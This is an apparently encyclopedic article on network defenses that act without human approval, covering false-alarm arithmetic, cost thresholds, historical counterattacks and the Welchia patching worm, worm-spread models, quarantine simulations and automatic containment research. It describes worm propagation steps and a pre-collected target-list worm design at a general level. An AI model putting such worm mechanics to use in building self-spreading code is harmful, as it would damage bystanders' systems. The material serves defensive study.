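# The Track Record of Network Defenses That Act Without Human Approval

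## What it means for a defense to act without approval

Organizations protect their computer networks with software that watches for break-ins. Much of that software only alerts staff, but some of it also blocks an address, quarantines a file or disconnects a computer from the network before anyone has looked at the alert. An autonomous response is a defensive action that software chooses and carries out without a person approving that particular action. Defenses of this kind date back at least to the late 1990s, long before language models. They have been hard to get right ever since because attacks are rare among the ordinary events on a network and because a defensive action can itself do damage.

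### Detection and response

Detecting an attack means judging that some activity is probably hostile, and responding means acting on that judgment. The difference matters most when the judgment is wrong, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken response stops somebody's work.

Products have long blurred the line between detection and prevention. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, covered both functions in a single handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A post on the security blog TaoSecurity, *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), had already objected to the draft. It pointed out that "prevention" products apply the same inspection logic as "detection" products, although vendors sold them as a cure for false positives (harmless activity treated as an attack). The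 objection still holds, because connecting a detector to a firewall makes its mistakes more harmful without making it more accurate.

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) lists the responses that software could carry out alone: ending the offending connection or session, rebooting the target, recording the session as evidence, and adding a rule that filters traffic. More responses are available now. The table orders them roughly by how much they can break, from least to most.

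| Response | What the software does | What a mistake can break |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an address | Drops traffic to or from one network address | Access for everyone who shares that address |
| Quarantining a file | Moves or locks a suspect file so that it cannot run | Any program that needs the file, sometimes the whole computer |
| Isolating a computer | Cuts the machine off from the rest of the network | The user's work, or every service the machine provides |
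| Disabling an account | Ends its sessions and refuses new logins | Everything that a person, or a program using the account, does on any machine |
| Patching | Changes a program to remove a flaw | The program, on every machine that receives the change |
| Rerouting traffic | Sends data along other paths | Whole sites, if the new path is wrong or overloaded |
| Strike-back | Acts on machines the defender does not own | The property of bystanders, and relations between states |

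The target matters as much as the action, so the order is only approximate. Even blocking an address can hit the wrong target. In December 2026 the FBI published 102 addresses tied to automated attacks, but it warned that cloud providers reassign addresses and that defenders should check the list against current data before blocking any (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Strike-back has the same weakness in a worse form, since an attacker can work through other people's computers. It depends on attribution, establishing who is responsible for an attack, and software has to do this in seconds if no person is involved.

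### Levels of human involvement

People can stand in four different relations to a defensive action:

- A person approves each action. The software prepares the isolation of a computer and then waits.
- A person can veto. The software goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, or reverses the step, in time.
- Actions are pre-approved. People authorize an action in advance for stated conditions, and the software carries it out whenever those conditions arise.
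- No one is involved. The software picks the action by itself, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

Any arrangement in which people do not approve each action counts as autonomous response. Real systems mix the arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which adapts an older scale from human factors research, has a level called bounded autonomy that combines pre-approval with a veto. The software may take reversible actions of limited consequence within bounds that people have set, a supervisor can halt it in real time, and people audit a sample of its actions later. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) sets its levels by how serious a mistake would be. Its framework, which borrows from the rules for self-driving cars, has an advisory state, a state for automatic actions that staff can undo within a fixed time, a state for high-impact actions that need authorization beforehand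 and review afterwards, and a halt state.

On these scales, authority is separate from intelligence. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) ranks a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A program that chooses its own diagnostic queries but cannot change anything ranks low in authority, below even a crude script that disables accounts.

The veto is the arrangement most likely to exist in policy but not in practice. Kang and colleagues propose measuring it as the probability that a qualified person overrides an action within a set time. They would estimate this from logs of how fast staff acknowledge alerts and from whether the override channel works. At three in the morning with nobody on call, the probability is zero and the veto has no effect.

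The argument for letting a defense act without approval is speed. An intruder who controls one computer uses it to reach others, so the damage grows while a request for approval waits. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, some intruders in 2026 attacks had gained privileged access within three hours of targeting an organization. Software can respond in seconds, at any hour, to many incidents at once.

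US agencies now accept that argument for modest actions. The FBI wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. It also wants organizations to decide beforehand who may approve a response that could interrupt an essential service. Where an organization hands defensive work to AI tools, the bureau advises requiring a person's approval for important decisions, according to *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a little more cautious. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organizations to designate authorized users who will perform "preapproved and tested containment actions", so approval is given in advance but a person still carries out the action.

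Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that fully unattended defense was not yet ordinary practice. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Axelsson used this example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (August 2000) to show that the same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks.

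If a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the detector will raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Its precision, the share of alarms that concern real attacks, is 9.9 out of roughly 1,010, or just under 1%.

Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. Even with perfect detection, it would still be about 1%. The false alarm rate matters far more, as Axelsson found for a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day. For two thirds of alarms to be genuine, even a detector that missed nothing could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. At that false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced precision only to 58%.

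Precision can improve in two ways. The first is to require a second, independent sign of attack. If another detector with the same error rates examines the 1,010 alarms, about ten true alarms and one false one remain, and precision rises to around 90%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a large file transfer that triggers one detector often triggers the next. Precision also improves when attacks become more frequent. With 100 malicious events a day instead of 10, the same detector reaches a precision of 9%. Axelsson doubted that intrusions would ever grow faster than the volume of harmless data, but CISA's warning that AI tools let attackers target more organizations, by more paths, suggests that on some networks they might.

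Having a person review the alarms does not solve the problem. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,010 alarms a day would take 21 eight-hour shifts. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and mills, thought that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. An analyst who has lost faith in the alarms may approve whatever the software proposes without checking it, which makes approval a formality.

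### When acting is worth it

A low precision does not by itself rule out automatic action. It depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm concerns a real attack. A wrong action costs C. A right one saves S, counted after subtracting whatever disruption the action causes even when it is justified. On average, acting gains p × S and loses (1 − p) × C, so it beats doing nothing when

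p × S > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + S).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold for any decision between two options. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to S, so neither needs a dollar value. Elkan also noted that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

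Isolating an office laptop by mistake, for example, wastes about an hour of one person's work, say C = 1, while isolating it during a real attack might save S = 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so software should isolate the laptop even when there is a 95% chance that it is not compromised. Mistakenly isolating a hospital server that staff need to treat patients might do more harm, say C = 50. If S is still 50, the threshold is 50/100, or 50%.

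The detector from the earlier example, with its precision of just under 1%, fails both tests. On a network made up only of such laptops, its thousand wrong isolations a day would do 1,000 units of harm, while its ten right ones would prevent about 495. If it flagged 0.04% of harmless events instead of 0.1%, its precision would rise to 2.4% and automatic isolation would prevent more harm than it caused. To achieve the same on a network of hospital servers, it would have to produce fewer than ten false alarms a day, a hundredfold improvement.

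The hospital figures rest on the debatable assumption that interrupting the server does fifty times as much harm as interrupting the laptop, but losing it to an attacker does no more harm. Lee and colleagues instead multiplied the damage from an attack by the importance of the machine, with five points for a firewall and one for a Windows workstation, and allowed the same multiplication for the harm done by responding. If C and S both grow in proportion to importance, it cancels out of C/(C + S), and the firewall gets the same threshold as the workstation. Much of the disagreement about automating the defense of critical machines is over which of the two harms grows faster as a machine becomes more important.

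Lee and colleagues also suggested that treating a legitimate user as an intruder can do as much harm as a denial-of-service attack (one that makes a machine unavailable) on the same machine, because the user loses access either way. For some attacks, they rated the damage below the cost of any response. They gave a quick scan of a network a damage of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the software should only log the scan, however certain the detection is.

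The comparison so far has been between acting and doing nothing, but in practice the alternative is usually to ask a person first. If the person would reach the right answer, automation prevents only the extra damage, D, that the attack does during the wait. The software should then act alone when p exceeds C/(C + D). If waiting for an analyst would lose 5 of the 50 units at stake on the laptop, the threshold rises from 2% to about 17%. Where attacks move slowly, or an analyst is always at hand, D is small and speed is a weak argument for automation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same trade-off. Responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes a policy on how long to wait.

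Reversibility lowers C. If staff can undo a mistaken isolation of the hospital server in a tenth of the time, and the harm grows in proportion to time, C falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold falls from 50% to 9%. This is the best argument for letting software isolate a machine but not erase it. Reversibility lowers C only if the reversal works when needed. Kang and colleagues would therefore require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action, and would suspend the software's authority if a rehearsal failed or exceeded its time limit.

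One of their scenarios shows the limits of undoing an action. Staff carrying out an approved migration rename files in bulk on an important application server. A program mistakes this for ransomware, which also renames files in bulk, so it isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that its software uses. The rollback works, but it can't make up for the time customers spent without the service. Kang and colleagues trace the error to the defense's lack of information about the migration. Reversing an action also requires somebody to notice that it was wrong, which can take a while on a quiet weekend.

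### Gaps in the public record

There is little evidence for putting real numbers into these formulas. S is largely a guess, because even the owner of a defense that stops an intrusion seldom knows what the intruder would have done next. Public cases are heavily skewed toward large failures, because an automatic defense that takes down an airline or a hospital makes the news, while stopped intrusions and small mistakes, such as cutting off a laptop for an hour, go unreported. Counting public cases therefore cannot yield a failure rate.

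Official sources supply little of the missing information. CISA said in late 2026 that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack tools, but a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies they had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December notice named no victims. Researchers often use simulations or invented cases. Lee and colleagues used traffic from a simulated military network, and Kang and colleagues applied their framework to scenarios they wrote themselves.

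Most figures for success come from the companies that sell the products, and they tend to favor the products. Even accurate figures can mislead. The maker of the detector in the worked example could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99.9% of all events correctly and catches 99% of attacks, yet if a customer let it act on every alarm, 99 of every 100 actions would hit something harmless. Kang and colleagues would bar the makers of purely advisory products from advertising "zero false positives". For a product that acts, the figures to look for are its precision on a live network, the number of actions used to calculate that precision, and how long staff took to undo the wrong actions.

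## Automatic counterattacks and a worm that patched, 1998 to 2006

Some of the earliest autonomous responses were counterattacks on other people's computers. The Pentagon counterattacked protesters in 1998, and two companies targeted spammers in 2004 and 2006. In 2003, someone released a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that broke into strangers' machines to repair them.

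### Hitting back at protesters and spammers

In September 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of artists and activists, staged a "virtual sit-in" at the Pentagon's website, DefenseLink, in support of the Zapatista rebels in Mexico. Anyone who opened the group's page received FloodNet, a small Java program that made the browser query DefenseLink every nine seconds (Schwartau, *Cyber-civil disobedience*, 1999). The group had announced the protest beforehand, so the Pentagon was ready. Government Executive's *DoD launches Internet counterattack* (1998) reported that the Pentagon's computers recognized FloodNet's requests and sent back a program that shut down the protester's browser. Ricardo Dominguez, a member of the group, described coffee cups appearing rapidly across the bottom of the screen before FloodNet froze.

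Attribution was unusually easy because the reply went straight back to the browser that had sent the request. Even so, it would also have disabled the browser of someone who had opened the group's page out of curiosity. DefenseLink stayed up, but the counterattack may not be the reason. Route Fifty's *DOD bites back at hackers preying on its Web servers* (1998) reports that the Frankfurt Stock Exchange, another target, also noticed little or no effect on its server, and mentions no counterattack by the exchange. The group talked of suing the government, and in January 1999 it released FloodNet to the public. The episode came years before the debate over automated strike-back between states. Schwartau called it the first known US military cyber counteroffensive against people inside the country, and officials disagreed over whether an 1878 law against using the military for domestic policing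 applied to it.

In November 2004, the web portal Lycos Europe used a screensaver called Make Love Not Spam against spammers. On each idle computer, it requested pages from spammers' websites to slow the sites down. People picked the targets by hand from public blacklists, and software handled everything else, including a "health check" intended to keep each server from collapsing (Virus Bulletin, *Lycos turns hippy on spam*, 2004). A Lycos spokesman promised that no target would fall below 5% of its bandwidth, according to The Irish Times' *Lycos abandons battle against spammers*.

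The campaign lasted about a week. Internet backbone providers blocked its website, and Lycos withdrew the screensaver after more than 110,000 downloads, according to the monitoring firm Netcraft. One target had added a line to its page that redirected all visitors to Lycos, so the screensavers may have been attacking their own download site (Naraine 2004, *Lycos Pulls Anti-Spam Vigilante Campaign*). Someone also e-mailed a fake copy that recorded victims' keystrokes. Netcraft first reported that the campaign had knocked two spam sites offline, then explained that it had measured the sites on days when Lycos was not targeting them (iTnews, *Trojan poses as spam-hating screensaver*). Its measurements therefore do not show whether the 5% limit held.

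Blue Security, an Israeli start-up, tried to stop spam with automated complaints. Users of its Blue Frog software reported their spam, and the company asked the spammer, the advertised website and the site's internet provider to take those users off the mailing list. If that failed, the company wrote a script that made each user's computer file an opt-out request on the site, entering it in the order form if there was no other way to send it. The company had about half a million users, so a site could receive hundreds of thousands of requests at once. *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds* (Singel, 2006) reported a dispute over whether this was legal. Peter Swire, a law professor who advised the company, held that US law entitled a person to send one opt-out request for each spam message. Anne Mitchell, who ran an anti-spam institute, thought that filling in order forms broke computer crime laws.

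Blue Security's chief executive, Eran Reshef, said that six of the world's ten largest spam operations had agreed to drop its users, but a spammer known as PharmaMaster fought back. Blue Security gave spammers an encrypted list they could use to remove its users from their mailing lists. By comparing his mailing list before and after the removal, PharmaMaster could identify Blue Frog users. Those users then received e-mails threatening 20 to 40 times as much spam unless they uninstalled the software, according to Tech Monitor.

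On May 2, 2006, PharmaMaster also began flooding the company's servers from a network of hijacked computers. Blue Security pointed its home page at its old blog on TypePad, which sent the flood there. Evers (2006) reported that about 10 million blogs on TypePad and its sister service LiveJournal were offline or barely reachable for several hours. According to Singel, the attack also affected hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers at the domain registrar Tucows. Reshef closed the service two weeks later, saying that major websites would go down within days if it stayed open. eWeek reported that another flood then took down his farewell message and more bystanders' sites.

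If Reshef's count is right, Blue Frog persuaded most of the big spammers. It failed because one opponent could do more damage than the company could withstand, and most of that damage fell on people who had never heard of Blue Frog. Digital Lifestyles' *Spammers 1 Internet 0 As Blue Security Surrender* quoted Todd Underwood of the network-monitoring firm Renesys as saying that anti-spam specialists had warned the founders about this. Swire concluded instead that the method could work if large internet providers or a government adopted it.

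### The Welchia worm

The patching worm of 2003 was a response to another worm, Blaster. Blaster began to spread on August 11 through a flaw in Remote Procedure Call (RPC), a Windows service that lets programs on different computers work together. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but few owners installed it promptly. By August 18 there were more than 572,000 infections, according to Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*.

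That day a second worm appeared, which antivirus companies called Welchia or Nachi. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) and the antivirus firm F-Secure describe how it worked:

1. An infected computer sent out pings, short messages that ask a machine to reply, to find addresses in use.
2. When a machine replied, the worm attacked it through the RPC flaw. On some Microsoft web servers it could also use a flaw in WebDAV, a feature for editing files over the web.
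3. The victim downloaded the worm from the computer that had attacked it, and stored it under the names of genuine Windows files.
4. The worm stopped Blaster if it was running and deleted its program file.
5. It checked the version of Windows, downloaded the matching RPC patch from Microsoft, installed it and restarted the computer.
6. The computer began pinging other addresses in search of new hosts.
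7. When the computer's clock reached 2004, the worm removed itself.

The owner of an infected machine had lost control of it, whatever the worm's purpose. A message hidden in the code read "I love my wife & baby :)" and said the worm would remove itself in 2004. But according to a notice in the University of North Texas web archive, the worm closed the RPC flaw so that no rival could remove it, then waited for commands.

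The repair was poor. The worm could fetch the patch for only four language versions of Windows, and F-Secure found that even this did not always work. Microsoft warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer vulnerable and interfere with a later, correct installation. The worm did not fix the WebDAV flaw.

### Why the pings disrupted networks

Welchia did most of its damage by searching for new hosts. Cisco, whose routers carried much of the traffic, explained that unless a faster forwarding method is switched on, a router's main processor handles the first packet to each new destination, and a stored entry speeds up the packets that follow. Ordinary traffic goes to the same destinations repeatedly, so few packets need the main processor. Welchia pinged random addresses, so the main processor had to handle a large share of its packets. The router also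 had to send back an error message if an address did not exist. Overloaded routers ran short of memory and dropped other people's traffic.

The pings multiplied as the worm spread. On August 21, Abilene, a network linking US universities, was receiving nearly 500,000 pings and similar messages a second, and the number was still rising (Pearson 2003, *Welchia/Nachi and ICMP on Abilene*). Many companies had protected the outer edge of their networks against Blaster, but once Welchia got inside, it could spread quickly among unpatched machines.

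The worm hit Air Canada on August 19, days after a blackout shut down most of the airline's operations. It disrupted the call center in Toronto and check-in systems across the country, so staff checked in passengers by hand, the Associated Press reported. It did not attack the systems that handled flight operations (The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*). The worm also interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support (CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*).

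The US Navy's intranet is the best-documented case. Its antivirus software had stopped Blaster, but there was no update for Welchia until the night of August 18, when thousands of its computers were already infected. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web service on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped. Three days later the worm still affected about 5,000 computers. Technicians had to travel to some small sites that could not receive the fix remotely, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003). By August 22 the network was about 95% operational.

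The worm did almost nothing to help the Navy. The Navy's intranet had no Blaster infections to remove, and the Navy was about to install Microsoft's patch that week. It had spent the previous month testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems.

Blocking the worm's traffic could also disrupt legitimate software and devices. Cisco suggested dropping packets of exactly 92 bytes, the size of Welchia's pings, but this would also disable a standard Windows tool for tracing network routes, which used packets of the same size. Blocking the protocol the worm used to copy itself could keep internet phones from starting, because they used it to load their software.

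Brent Van Dussen, a network operator who had tracked the worm since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004) that owners had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected machines before the worm began removing itself in January. At another provider, Welchia had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows until then (Lewinski (2004), in *Nachi*). The expiry date worked as a safety feature, but it took effect more than four months after the damage began.

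### The argument over benevolent worms

One argument for a benevolent worm is that people patch slowly. Symantec, a security company, expected large, scattered organizations to need weeks or months to install the RPC patch, according to its notice *W32.Welchia.Worm*, published by Scoop. Meanwhile, every computer infected with Blaster kept attacking others, so a careless owner's delay harmed other people. A repairing worm can spread without an inventory of machines and reach forgotten ones. Supporters could also argue that Welchia was merely badly written, and that a better worm would ping slowly, install the patch correctly and expire within a week.

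Better code would have prevented much of the damage in August 2003, but a worm that searches slowly loses some of the speed that was the reason for releasing it. Its author also cannot test a patch on machines he has never seen, or tell whether a restart will interrupt a word processor or a check-in desk. In the threshold C/(C + S), C is the harm from a mistake, and the author neither knows how large it is nor suffers any of it. A harmful worm is also hard to stop. An author could build in a remote off switch, but any channel for sending commands to thousands of machines would be valuable to anyone who took it over.

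*msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), by the Berkeley researcher Nicholas Weaver, cited a report that three quarters of the Navy's intranet had become unusable and called it the "final nail in the coffin" of defensive worms. The Navy's account was milder, and officials denied that the network had gone offline. A Navy captain said afterwards that he wished the service had installed the patch two days earlier, which supports part of the case for defensive worms. But his remark is an argument for owners to patch faster and doesn't justify outsiders doing it for them. Despite the outage, a second version of Welchia began to spread in February 2004 (Ullrich, in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*).

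### Remote removal with a court's permission

Governments now do some of this work under warrants. Between August 2024 and January 3, 2025, the FBI deleted PlugX, malware that China-backed hackers had used, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It obtained nine warrants, according to the Justice Department. It first tested the deletion commands to make sure they did not affect the computers' legitimate functions, and it notified owners through their internet providers. The commands went to computers that already had PlugX, so the FBI did not need a program that copied itself onto new machines.

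In an earlier operation, the FBI deleted stolen and malicious files from routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over through malware called Moobot. It then changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote access until the owners could secure them, a change the Justice Department stressed was reversible. In the most recent removal, which the Justice Department announced on November 12 in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), authorities cleared the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized web domains. They blamed the malware for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, according to Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*.

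With such a warrant, a judge approves the deletion in advance, but the computer's owner may learn of it only afterwards. Testing and a defined set of targets remove much of the risk that Welchia posed, but they take time. The PlugX deletions ran for more than four months, whereas Blaster infected over half a million computers in its first week.

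## Quarantining worms faster than people can react, 2001 to 2008

Slammer spread around the world in ten minutes in January 2003, much faster than Blaster or Welchia. From Slammer and Code Red, the 2001 worm, researchers concluded that people could not contain a worm by hand. Unlike Welchia's author, who tried to repair infected machines, they wanted networks to block a worm's traffic automatically and leave the repairs for later.

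### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked Microsoft's IIS web server through a flaw the company had patched in June 2001. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On July 19 a version that chose addresses at random infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute, according to *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown. Owners were slow to install the patch. In the last week of July the share of patched computers grew by about 1.5% a day. It jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on August 1.

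Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003, and attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It fit into one 404-byte packet and, unlike Code Red, didn't have to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its internet link allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. The flood of packets disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call center's data terminals.

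Many sites began filtering Slammer within an hour, which relieved their congested links but protected almost no machines because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, since few important services used the same port (the number that tells a computer which program should receive a packet). Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the study, called Slammer "poorly written and unsophisticated" in his lecture slides and raised the question of whether a worm could infect its targets in under half a second.

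### The epidemic equation

A simple equation from epidemiology describes such worms fairly well. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it for Code Red. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. Later on, a share a of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it adds only K(1 − a) new ones an hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

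da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of targets. The equation assumes that every infected machine spreads the worm equally fast, that the worm picks addresses at random and that nobody patches any machines during the outbreak.

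Staniford and his co-authors fitted Code Red's spread with K = 1.8 per hour, and Moore, Shannon and Brown with K = 1.6. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated K at about 7 per minute for Slammer, and gave doubling times of 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Those times match 1/K, the time one machine needs to find its first victim, but the equation gives a doubling time of ln 2/K, which is about 26 minutes for Code Red and 6 seconds for Slammer.

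Suppose that Code Red starts on one machine, that 360,000 machines are vulnerable and that a perfect filter stops all further infections after a certain reaction time. With K = 1.8, the equation gives these totals:

| Reaction time | Machines infected |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 37 |
| 4 hours | 1,300 |
| 6 hours | 43,000 |
| 8 hours | 300,000 |
| 10 hours | 358,000 |

Waiting for a person from the second hour to the fourth adds about 1,300 infected machines, but waiting from the sixth to the eighth adds more than 250,000. This extra damage is the D in the earlier threshold C/(C + D). With Slammer's figures, a filter that started after one minute would leave about 1,100 machines infected, and one that started after two minutes would leave about 71,000 of 75,000 infected. The real worm spread somewhat more slowly because its traffic congested the network links it used.

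An attacker can also skip the slow early spread that gives defenders time. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that carries a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets, collected beforehand, and passes half of its remaining list to each new victim. If it infected 10,000 machines that way within seconds, the defenders in the Code Red example would have about five fewer hours to respond.

### How fast and how widely a quarantine must work

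In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied what an automatic quarantine would have to achieve, regardless of its technology. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. The researchers varied the reaction time, the blocking method and the number of networks taking part, and ran each case at least 100 times because a few lucky hits early on can make an outbreak much larger than average. They counted a quarantine as fully effective if, in 95% of runs, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

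The researchers first assumed that every machine on the internet took part. Blocking by address, which drops all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, worked only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. An infected machine that tries ten of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses each second needs about 20 minutes to hit one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. If the filters block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise, the worm keeps spreading.

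Blocking by content drops any packet that contains a signature, a string of bytes typical of the worm. One signature stops every copy, including those on machines that nobody has yet identified, so defenders had two hours to react. The simulated worm spread at K = 3 per hour, faster than the real Code Red, which would have left them a little longer. To limit the infection to 10% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they blocked by address, or 18 minutes if they blocked by content. At 1,000 addresses a second, they had to react within about two minutes even if they blocked by content.

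The results got worse when only some networks took part. The simulation used a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet on the day of the Code Red outbreak. When 75% of customer networks had content filters at their edges that reacted in two hours, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through a few large ones. But when the worm tried 100 addresses a second, it reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines even if filters at the top 100 providers reacted in under a second, because it could still spread through the few paths they did not cover.

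These figures are optimistic because the simulated detector never mistook harmless traffic for a worm, and the worm never changed its code. Moore and colleagues called the task daunting. A real version would have needed dozens of competing providers to let software block their customers' traffic within minutes. A company could block traffic among its own machines without any outside agreement.

### Throttling and scan detection inside a company

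Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard (HP) started from the observation that a computer in normal use mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, whereas a worm contacts many new ones. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned this into a program that limits outgoing connections:

1. The throttle keeps a list of the five machines that the computer contacted most recently, and lets connections to them through at once.
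2. It puts a connection to any other machine in a queue.
3. Once a second, it releases the connection at the front of the queue and updates the list.
4. If the queue reaches 100, it blocks all further connection attempts.

Because of the third step, mistakes do little harm. A user who opens several new websites at once just waits a second or two. Only the last step cuts the computer off. In laboratory tests, the throttle stopped the Nimda worm after 0.25 seconds, when a single connection had escaped, and Slammer after 0.02 seconds. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. With throttles on three quarters of the machines, it infected about half of them in that time, and with throttles on every machine it could not spread. Throttles on half the machines or fewer reduced the traffic but did not slow the infection.

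Researchers who used the throttle noticed no slowdown, and when Twycross and Williamson simulated it on recordings of HP's internal traffic, it mistook no legitimate traffic for a worm. These results were preliminary, and Twycross and Williamson didn't report the number of computers or the length of the recordings, so a false-positive rate can't be calculated. They also didn't test worms slow enough to stay under the limit. Code Red would have avoided any delay by contacting one new address a second, but in the quarantine simulation its infections would then have taken more than two hours to double instead of 14 minutes, which is slow enough for people to take part in the response.

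Scan detectors look for failed connection attempts rather than rapid ones. A worm that guesses addresses mostly reaches ones where nothing answers, while ordinary programs usually have the address of a machine that will respond. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, designed a detector simple enough for cheap, fast network hardware. It stopped a scanning machine after fewer than ten scans, with what they described as a "very low false-positive rate".

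Sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method, lets the designer choose the error rate. Jung, Milito and Paxson used it for two detectors in *On the Adaptive Real-Time Detection of Fast-Propagating Network Worms*. If 80% of an ordinary machine's connections succeed but only 20% of a scanner's do, a scanner's connection is four times as likely to fail as an ordinary machine's and a quarter as likely to succeed. The detector therefore starts a machine's score at 1, multiplies it by four for each failure and divides it by four for each success. To catch 99% of scanners and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary machines, it should act when the score passes 0.99/0.01 = 99, which takes four failures in a row.

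The calculation treats each failed connection as separate evidence, but several failures can have the same harmless cause. A laptop that wakes from sleep on the wrong network may fail to reach its mail server, its printer and two file servers. False alarms could also be far more frequent than worms. If a detector wrongly isolated one machine in 1,000 each day, a company with 20,000 machines would lose the use of 20 a day, while a worm might come once a year.

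Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) tested several ways of limiting connections against recordings of real traffic and attacks from a sizable network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. People and programs normally look up a name before they connect, but a worm that picks addresses at random does not.

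### Writing signatures automatically

Content blocking allowed six times as long to react in the simulation, but somebody had to supply the signature, and in 2003 that was usually a skilled person working on one worm at a time. Three research systems tried to automate the job. Hyang-Ah Kim and Brad Karp's Autograph (2004) worked in five steps:

1. It looked for outside addresses that had tried to reach several internal addresses where nothing answered, and treated them as probable scanners.
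2. When one of these scanners did get through to a machine, Autograph stored what it sent.
3. It cut the stored messages into blocks. The content itself determined where the cuts fell, so a few extra bytes at the start of a message did not shift all the later blocks.
4. It counted how many messages contained each block, chose the most common one as a signature, set aside the messages that contained it and repeated the count on the rest.
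5. It passed the signatures to a filter.

EarlyBird, which Savage and three colleagues in San Diego built the same year, skipped the first step. It searched all the traffic on a link for short strings that appeared often and traveled from many sources to many destinations. Worms produce this pattern, but so do spam, popular file-sharing programs and the standard opening lines of web requests. So EarlyBird needed a list of harmless strings to ignore, and a filter could have blocked legitimate traffic if a common string was missing from the list.

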